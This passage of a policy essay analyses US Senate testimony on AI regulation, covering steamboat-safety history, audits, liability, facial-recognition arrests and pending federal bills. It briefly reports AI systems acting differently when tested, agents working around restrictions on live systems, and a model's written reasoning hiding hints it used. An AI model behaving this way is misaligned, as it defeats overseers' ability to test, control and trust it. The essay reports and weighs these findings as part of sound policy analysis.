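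Unlike dogs, however, companies can lobby the people who set their incentives. Vallor herself complains that surrender to corporate lobbies has become the political default, so the companies helped create the incentives she excuses them for following, and they deserve some of the blame. Her argument is more useful as advice about remedies, because changing what a company can profit from usually works better than shaming it.

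She is confident that legislators can do this because they have done it before. In the 1960s, she says, airliners crashed alarmingly often. Governments rewarded investment in safety, required the industry to cooperate with regulators and capped the liability of responsible companies, and flying became far safer while the industry grew. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* partly credits the US investigators who work out the cause of each crash so that others can learn from it. Better engines and navigation also made flying safer.

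### Steamboats, 1824 to 1871

Vallor's most detailed example is the steamboat, whose boilers tended to explode at or near docks. On early boats the engine's main shaft drove the pump that fed water to the boiler, so the pump stopped when the boat did. The crew kept the fire burning to save time, so the water level fell and the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. At the time, even engineers disagreed about the cause.

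*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that boiler explosions killed some 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. After the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbor and killed 13 people, Congress considered a bill in 1824 but did not pass it. Another bill failed in 1832. In the meantime the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study the problem, and its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen.

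In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that summer. It required federal judges to appoint inspectors but did not define a safe boiler. Owners paid the inspector $5 per inspection, which was his only income from the job, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

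*Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, records seven explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before Congress legislated again. The new law required inspectors, now paid by the government, to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. It capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, required a safety valve in a locked case so that crews could not tamper with it, and introduced licenses for engineers and pilots.

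Langlois and colleagues compiled figures for boats on the western rivers before and after the two laws. Explosions killed an average of about 0.29 people a year per million person-miles traveled from 1825 to 1838, 0.09 from 1839 to 1852, and 0.03 from 1853 to 1860. Travel had already been getting safer since the 1820s as builders and crews learned, and once the economists accounted for that trend, they found no effect of the 1838 law but a large effect of the 1852 law. In the eight years after the 1852 law, the rate of explosions averaged more than 60 percent below what they projected without it. New pumps that kept working at the dock also spread just before 1852, so the law's exact share of the improvement is uncertain.

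Even good rules needed enforcement. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard. More than 1,700 died, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on lessons for AI. In 1871 Congress gave the inspection service central control and let inspectors limit the number of passengers.

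Vallor wrote that the government took "bold, quick steps" from 1838. The laws of 1838 and 1852 followed quickly after disasters, though the 1871 law came almost six years after the *Sultana*. But it took 28 years from the first bill to pass a law that measurably worked, and 47 years to establish central enforcement. Vallor also acknowledged that steamboat governance took decades to stabilize, which fits the record better. *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem* (Ganesh, 2024) also describes governments as "typically reluctant to regulate technologies". Bhargavi Ganesh was Vallor's doctoral student, and the testimony drew on her research. The history of steamboats shows that a government can learn to control a dangerous machine that experts do not fully understand, but that many people can die before it does.

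### "Once this is unleashed"

Senator Johnson doubted that the government could control AI, and Vallor replied that two centuries of regulation had left the country better prepared than ever. Johnson answered that regulating transportation was "completely different" from regulating a system that learns and might become self-aware. He then turned to Acemoglu and jobs, so Vallor responded later, during Peters's questions. She agreed that nobody could simply copy aviation rules for AI, and said lawmakers should keep adjusting incentives and powers until they got the results they wanted. Acemoglu thought regulation was possible but much harder than for earlier technologies.

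Her reply answers the objection that AI is new, since every technology was new once, but not the objection about learning. An AI system may recognize a test and act differently during it, which a boiler cannot do. Trial and error also requires that society survive the errors and have time to correct them. *Managing AI Risks* (2023), which Bengio co-wrote, warns that while the world took decades to confront climate change, "for AI, decades could be too long".

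Speed also makes it harder to write precise rules. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* criticizes SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, for leaving technical details to later decisions, much as the 1838 law let each inspector decide what "safe" meant. But the bill's precise thresholds would have become outdated much faster than a pressure limit for boilers. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, and computing was becoming so cheap that equally large models would soon have cost too little to qualify.

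### Assessments, audits and liability

Vallor's first recommendation was that, before anyone uses an AI system, its developers assess its effect on fundamental rights with help from the people it will affect. She wanted to start with systems that support government decisions, and cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. Its risk-scoring system treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Families went into debt, some lost custody of their children, and the government resigned in January 2021.

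An assessment could have caught the use of nationality, but by itself it would not have changed the strict rules under which a family could lose its whole allowance over a small mistake, or the court decisions that upheld those rules for years. To prevent a similar scandal, an assessment has to cover what officials do with a score as well as how the software produces it.

The Trump administration's April 2025 guidance requires US federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before using it, but officials can grant waivers and the guidance does not bind private developers. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring assessments for AI used in areas such as hiring and lending, then postponed it before it took effect. The European Union's AI Act requires public bodies and some companies, such as banks that score borrowers, to assess AI's effect on fundamental rights. EU legislators agreed in 2026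 to delay that duty from August 2026 to December 2027. The duty falls on the organizations that use the AI, whereas Vallor wanted developers to do the assessments.

She also asked for independent audits throughout a high-risk system's life, because a system can change or encounter conditions that nobody tested. In the Dutch case, an outside auditor could have checked how many of the parents the system flagged had committed fraud. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, as the steamboat inspectors of 1838 did. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes that developers document their safety practices from the start of development and disclose them to an independent auditor.

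No federal law requires such audits. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but when researchers checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their software is covered, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a missing audit is a violation. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to undergo independent audits. The EU's AI Act lets most makers of high-risk systems check their own compliance.

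The remaining recommendation was to give people ways to contest AI decisions and obtain compensation. Dutch parents often could not find out why the authority suspected them, which made it almost impossible to appeal effectively. Congress has passed no general AI liability law, so American plaintiffs rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and the parties later settled. By late 2026 OpenAI faced lawsuits from families and from state attorneys general. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but a new product liability directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software.

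When Peters asked for one thing the government should do, Vallor chose incentives, with clear penalties for companies that innovate carelessly and perhaps a cap on liability for those that invest in safety. She had told Butler that those who profit most from innovation should bear most of its costs, as polluters do when they must pay for their pollution. A cap conflicts with that principle. If a careful company causes $10 billion of harm and its liability is capped at $1 billion, the victims or the public must bear the other $9 billion. That may be reasonable if it encourages companies to be careful, but the cap depends on the audits to verify that they were. No US federal law combines such penalties with a liability cap for AI.

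### Are the claims of extinction risk exaggerated?

Vallor wrote that many claims about AI destroying humanity are "wildly exaggerated and scientifically unsound". She chose not to argue the point at length, because AI might still weaken our ability to manage nuclear, climate and biological dangers. She objected mostly to the effects of such claims, writing that they draw attention away from those dangers and from people AI already harms, and help companies ask for public money and freedom from regulation in return for protecting us. She quoted John Locke's remark about people who guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions.

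Those are good reasons to distrust a company that asks for such a bargain, but they aren't evidence of how likely extinction is. A company can exploit a real danger, and Bengio wants more regulation, which is the opposite of the bargain Vallor describes.

Bengio answers the charge of distraction with a comparison: nobody should ignore future sea level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. Audits, monitoring and regulation would help with both present and future harms. He also distinguishes an unlikely event from an uncertain one, and breaks the danger into four probabilities:

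Risk = A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

A is the chance that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI. B is the chance that someone would then direct it toward a catastrophe, and C is the chance that someone would make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend. D is the chance that existing defenses would hold. Suppose, for illustration, that A is 50 percent, B is 20 percent, C is 30 percent and D is 90 percent. The result is 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.1, or 2.2 percent, which is more risk than any regulator would accept for an airliner, even with a 90 percent chance that defenses hold. The 0.44 is the chance that B, C or both happen, assuming they are independent, which they may not be. The result is not the chance of extinction, because his catastrophes also include the collapse of democracy.

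A critic who calls the risk wildly exaggerated has to argue that at least one of these numbers is much closer to safety. In 2023, A was the easiest to attack because superhuman AI seemed remote. It is harder to attack now that AI systems match or beat experts at many demanding tasks. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had worked around restrictions, sometimes on other organizations' live systems. The reported harm was mostly minor, and an agent that oversteps while finishing a task is a long way from one that could end civilization. But the reports make C harder to dismiss, and they support Johnson's point that software that finds its own way to a goal is harder to control than a vehicle.

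They also make Vallor's case for outside oversight stronger than she did. She recommended to Senator Hassan that companies report incidents as an early warning system. Companies now report some incidents, but they largely decide what to look for and how much to publish, and in some cases months passed before the people affected learned what had happened.

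## Hu on whether law will govern AI or AI will govern law

Margaret Hu thinks the law should set the rules for what AI systems may do and what the public learns about it, rather than leaving companies to decide for themselves. She says that either the law governs AI or AI governs the law, a view she bases on the unusual claim that AI is "more of a philosophy than a technology".

In her written testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Hu argues that AI systems influence what people treat as knowledge by turning huge amounts of data into categories, rankings and predictions. Companies use them to organize markets, and governments use them to make decisions about individuals. All of this steers people's lives without anyone having voted on it, and Hu calls AI a "shortcut to governance". She fears it could become a way of governing that competes with constitutional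 law.

She uses "constitutional law" to mean a set of commitments as well as a text. People have rights that the government must respect even when it would be more efficient not to. Power is divided among Congress, which writes the laws, the president, who carries them out, and the courts, which settle disputes about them. The government must follow due process, and its authority depends on the consent of the people.

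Software can weaken several of these commitments at once. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Many lost hours, and neither they nor the nurses could find out why. The formula had in effect become a rule, though no legislator had seen it. In 2018 a state judge stopped the responsible agency from using the algorithm because it had not properly told the public about the change. Hu's worry is therefore realistic, but ordinary administrative law could deal with the problem once somebody recognized the software as a rule.

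When Peters asked what was missing from the debate, Hu said that AI was challenging the assumption that law comes before every other form of power. She thought technology companies were beginning to treat themselves as equal to the law, although Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate.

### Three opaque boxes

Critics often call AI a black box because outsiders cannot see how it reaches its results. Hu describes three "opaque boxes" and finds a counterpart to each in constitutional law.

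| Stage | In AI | In constitutional law |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Data and algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect or that nobody can fully explain | A short text whose authors left most of their reasoning in other papers |
| Translation | Assumptions that developers, sellers and users bring to a system, sometimes unknowingly | Judges' choices among methods of interpretation, such as text, history and precedent |
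| Application | Effects on people who may not know that AI is involved | The Constitution's effects on who holds power and rights in practice |

She had used a similar scheme in a 2017 article, *Algorithmic Jim Crow*. She argued there that screening everyone with the same system looks equal but can still discriminate through how people design the system, interpret its results and act on them.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

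Senator Butler asked Hu about innocent people police had arrested because of facial recognition. Hu replied that AI absorbs "historically problematic information" along with the rest of its data, but she did not discuss a specific case. One of the best documented is that of Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit.

In October 2018 a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a Detroit store. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through facial recognition software, which searched a database that included driver's license photos. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, his expired license photo was only the ninth most likely match. Detroit police put the photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested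 him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

Williams could challenge almost nothing about the design. He had given the state his photo so that he could drive, and nobody had asked whether the police could search it. He also could not test the software on Black faces before it made him a suspect. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had found in 2019 that many algorithms, when comparing pairs of photos, produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. Defendants who go to trial may learn more, depending on the court. A Florida appeals court refused in 2018 to give a defendant the other photos that the software had suggested. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that a defendant was entitled to details of the software and its error rates.

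In the translation stage, people turned a possible match into a suspect. The state police warned in capital letters in their report that the match was not a positive identification. The detective still treated the contractor's choice from the lineup as confirmation, although the contractor was comparing a blurry image with a face the software had selected because it resembled that image. Williams could have asked a judge to exclude the lineup, but only after his arrest. He learned about the software during questioning, when he held the picture next to his face and a detective said the computer must have got it wrong.

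The law gave him real remedies only at the application stage. Prosecutors dropped the case, and he sued the city for arresting him without probable cause. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based solely on a facial recognition result or a lineup that follows directly from one. Those rules are sensible, but they came more than four years after the arrest and bind only Detroit.

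Hu's scheme is useful here because it separates the mistakes and shows how late Williams could contest them. The case fits her slogan less well, because the software did not order an arrest, and the police officers who did had ignored a written warning.

### Are the boxes really alike?

A judge's interpretation of the Fourth Amendment's ban on "unreasonable searches" can be hard to predict, but judges usually publish their reasons, the losing side can appeal, and later courts can reject the reasoning. Juries give no reasons, and the Supreme Court issues some emergency orders without explanation. Even then, the parties know that somebody made a decision and who it was, while people whom an algorithm has screened out of a job or a loan may not.

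Chatbots can also produce reasons, but these may not be the ones that led to the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by slipping hints into questions. When the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Judges can hide their motives too, but their published reasons have legal force regardless, and a higher court can overturn a decision because the reasons are bad.

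Hu also uses the comparison to warn that lawyers and judges can fill constitutional law with old biases and antidemocratic ideologies. In 1896, for example, the Supreme Court decided that racial segregation was compatible with equal protection, and it didn't reject that view for public schools until 1954. So even if law governs AI, it still matters what the law requires and permits, and whether the people it harms can change it.

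Much of what Hu says in calling AI a philosophy amounts to the more modest claim that AI systems carry the values of their makers and their data. The modest claim is easier to test, because researchers can measure error rates and examine how developers chose the data. It also fits the variety of AI better. In Adkins's transcript, Vallor reminds Senator Rosen that AI is many kinds of technology suited to different purposes, and a license plate reader and a chatbot hardly share a philosophy.

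Hu's stronger claim does add a point about legitimacy. People accept court rulings they dislike because they accept how courts reach them, and they might come to accept a machine's decisions in the same way. But her premise that AI can carry an ideology does not lead to any particular policy. President Trump shared that premise, and in July 2025 he signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directing agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. His order left the government to judge which models were neutral.

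### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Hu noted that one AI company was already calling its rules a constitution. She was referring to Anthropic, whose training method had a model criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles. Her source was a *New York Times* article about an experiment in which Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write such principles and trained a chatbot on the result.

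In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its model Claude. The company gives it "final authority" when it conflicts with other guidelines for Claude. Anthropic says the legal sense of "constitution" can mislead, because the document is mainly about what "constitutes" Claude, its character and values. Anthropic also keeps the final say on safety for its own official decision-making. It says this is because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it has any special wisdom. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

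On paper, Anthropic places its authority under the law, as Hu would want. But the company writes the constitution, trains Claude on it, judges whether the training worked and can rewrite the text when it likes. By Hu's standards, this arrangement lacks separation of powers and consent. Customers can choose another chatbot, but people cannot opt out when an employer or a government uses Claude to make decisions about them.

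### From a triangle to a quadrilateral

In the traditional social contract, citizens deal directly with their government and can challenge it when it denies them a right. The Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued in *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) that this model no longer fits online speech, which involves a triangle of states, companies that run the internet's infrastructure, and speakers. A government that dislikes a post can pressure the platform to remove it instead of prosecuting the author, so the author never gets to defend the post in court.

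Hu extended the triangle to constitutional rights in general and added AI systems as a fourth corner, which raised the number of relationships from three to six. In her "constitutional quadrilateral", rights depend on negotiation among government, citizens and civil society, technology companies, and AI. Someone who loses a public benefit might have to question the agency, the company that sold it the software and the system itself, and might not get a full explanation from any of them. Hu doubted that this kind of negotiation was compatible with constitutional democracy.

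The drawback of the fourth corner is that treating AI as a party makes it easier for people to blame the computer, as the detective did, even though an AI system cannot hold office or pay damages. But AI agents sometimes do things nobody told them to do, and people can run freely downloadable models without the developer's supervision. It makes sense to give AI its own corner as a place where rights can get lost, as long as a person or organization remains responsible for what happens there.

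### Should companies owe users loyalty?

Senator Ossoff wanted something more basic than a list of banned practices, which he compared to whack-a-mole. He asked Hu about Balkin's proposal to treat companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must protect a client's secrets, act with care and put the client's interests first. Balkin would apply similar duties to online companies because they know a lot about their users, who know little about them. Judges could then develop the details case by case.

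Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders, who profit from the advertising business that Acemoglu criticized. A doctor, by contrast, does not normally profit from keeping patients ill. Khan and Pozen thought that a company funded by advertising could not be loyal to both its shareholders and its users, and that the proposal might distract lawmakers from breaking up or restructuring the largest platforms.

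Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors may pursue profit only within the law. If the law required loyalty to users, shareholders could not demand that a company violate it. He wanted the duties to change how companies make money, and he also supported antitrust enforcement.

That answers the objection from corporate law, but judges would still have the harder job of deciding what loyalty means for a business that depends on targeted advertising. Depending on how strictly they defined it, the duty might rule out much of that business or permit nearly everything the companies already do. Hu did not say how strict a duty she preferred. She acknowledged that Balkin's model described a new social contract, and then suggested going further with a constitutional amendment.

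### Hu's constitutional remedies

An amendment making privacy a fundamental right would need a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and ratification by 38 states. Ossoff called the idea intriguing but pointed to the effort it would take, adding that Congress had failed to pass even a meaningful privacy statute. Congress still has not passed a comprehensive privacy statute or sent a privacy amendment to the states.

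Neither of them mentioned that most constitutional rights restrain only governments, so a simple right to privacy might not restrain an advertising company. Hu's suggestion that the amendment also empower Congress to legislate could solve this. Another model is California, where voters added privacy to the state constitution in 1972 and the state's supreme court later held that the right also applies to private organizations.

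Judges could adopt a wider reading of the Fourth Amendment without a vote by lawmakers. The Supreme Court had already moved in that direction in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's past phone locations from a phone company. A similar argument could apply to a facial recognition search of every driver's photo in a state. But the Court has not extended *Carpenter* that far, and it is harder to argue for protecting photos that people gave to the government than a detailed record of their movements.

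### Amending the Civil Rights Act

When Peters asked for one thing the government should do, Hu proposed amending the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to cover AI-driven discrimination in criminal justice, housing, mortgages and employment. The act already covers some of this. Suppose a hiring program accepts 60 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants. Under disparate impact law, rejected Black applicants do not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. The employer must show that the program's criteria are related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicants can win if the employer refused to use an equally effective alternative that would reject fewer Black applicants.

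The doctrine suits algorithms because a program can discriminate without anyone intending it. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed an applicant to pursue such claims against Workday, whose software screens candidates for many employers. The gaps are larger outside employment. The act also bars discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, including most police departments, but since 2001 individuals have been able to sue under that part only for intentional discrimination. Housing and lending fall mainly under other statutes, which Congress would probably have to amend too.

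Federal policy has moved away from Hu's proposal. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases as little priority as the law allows, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for recipients of federal money. Workers can still sue because the order cannot repeal the employment statute, but they can expect less help from the government. Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would ban discriminatory algorithms in important decisions and require independent evaluations. It would be a separate law, not an amendment to the 1964 act, and Congress has not passed it.

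The administration's rules for agencies' own use of AI give Hu part of what she wanted. They call for the assessments that Vallor also recommended, human oversight, and a way to appeal high-impact decisions. But they omit the Biden administration's explicit instructions to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, and they do not apply to local police. Hu has continued to write about policing. In *Critical Data Theory* (2024), she urged legal scholars to examine how AI can reinforce existing hierarchies, especially in law enforcement.

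### State laws and the new federal bills

With little federal AI law in place, states wrote their own rules, and the Trump administration tried to stop them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, but Congress can override one (called preemption).

For much of 2026, the main proposals in Congress would have overridden state AI laws. A draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have overridden some of them for three years, Roll Call reported in June in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the preemption clause was aimed at state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Congress Should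 Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but he still found the clause too broad and thought it would make the draft do more harm than good. A Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

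By December the politics had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Hu had asked for rules made before harm occurs, and these proposals come close to that.

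Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Both bills would have independent organizations do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would go further. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable when their models did unintended things to third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which would in effect let it ban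 fully automated AI research. But most of these powers would take 18 months to start, a long time at the current pace of progress.

The bills would do much less about the harm Butler raised, because they focus on the most advanced models and a police department can arrest the wrong person using a far simpler one. They also have little time to pass. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress under Democratic control.
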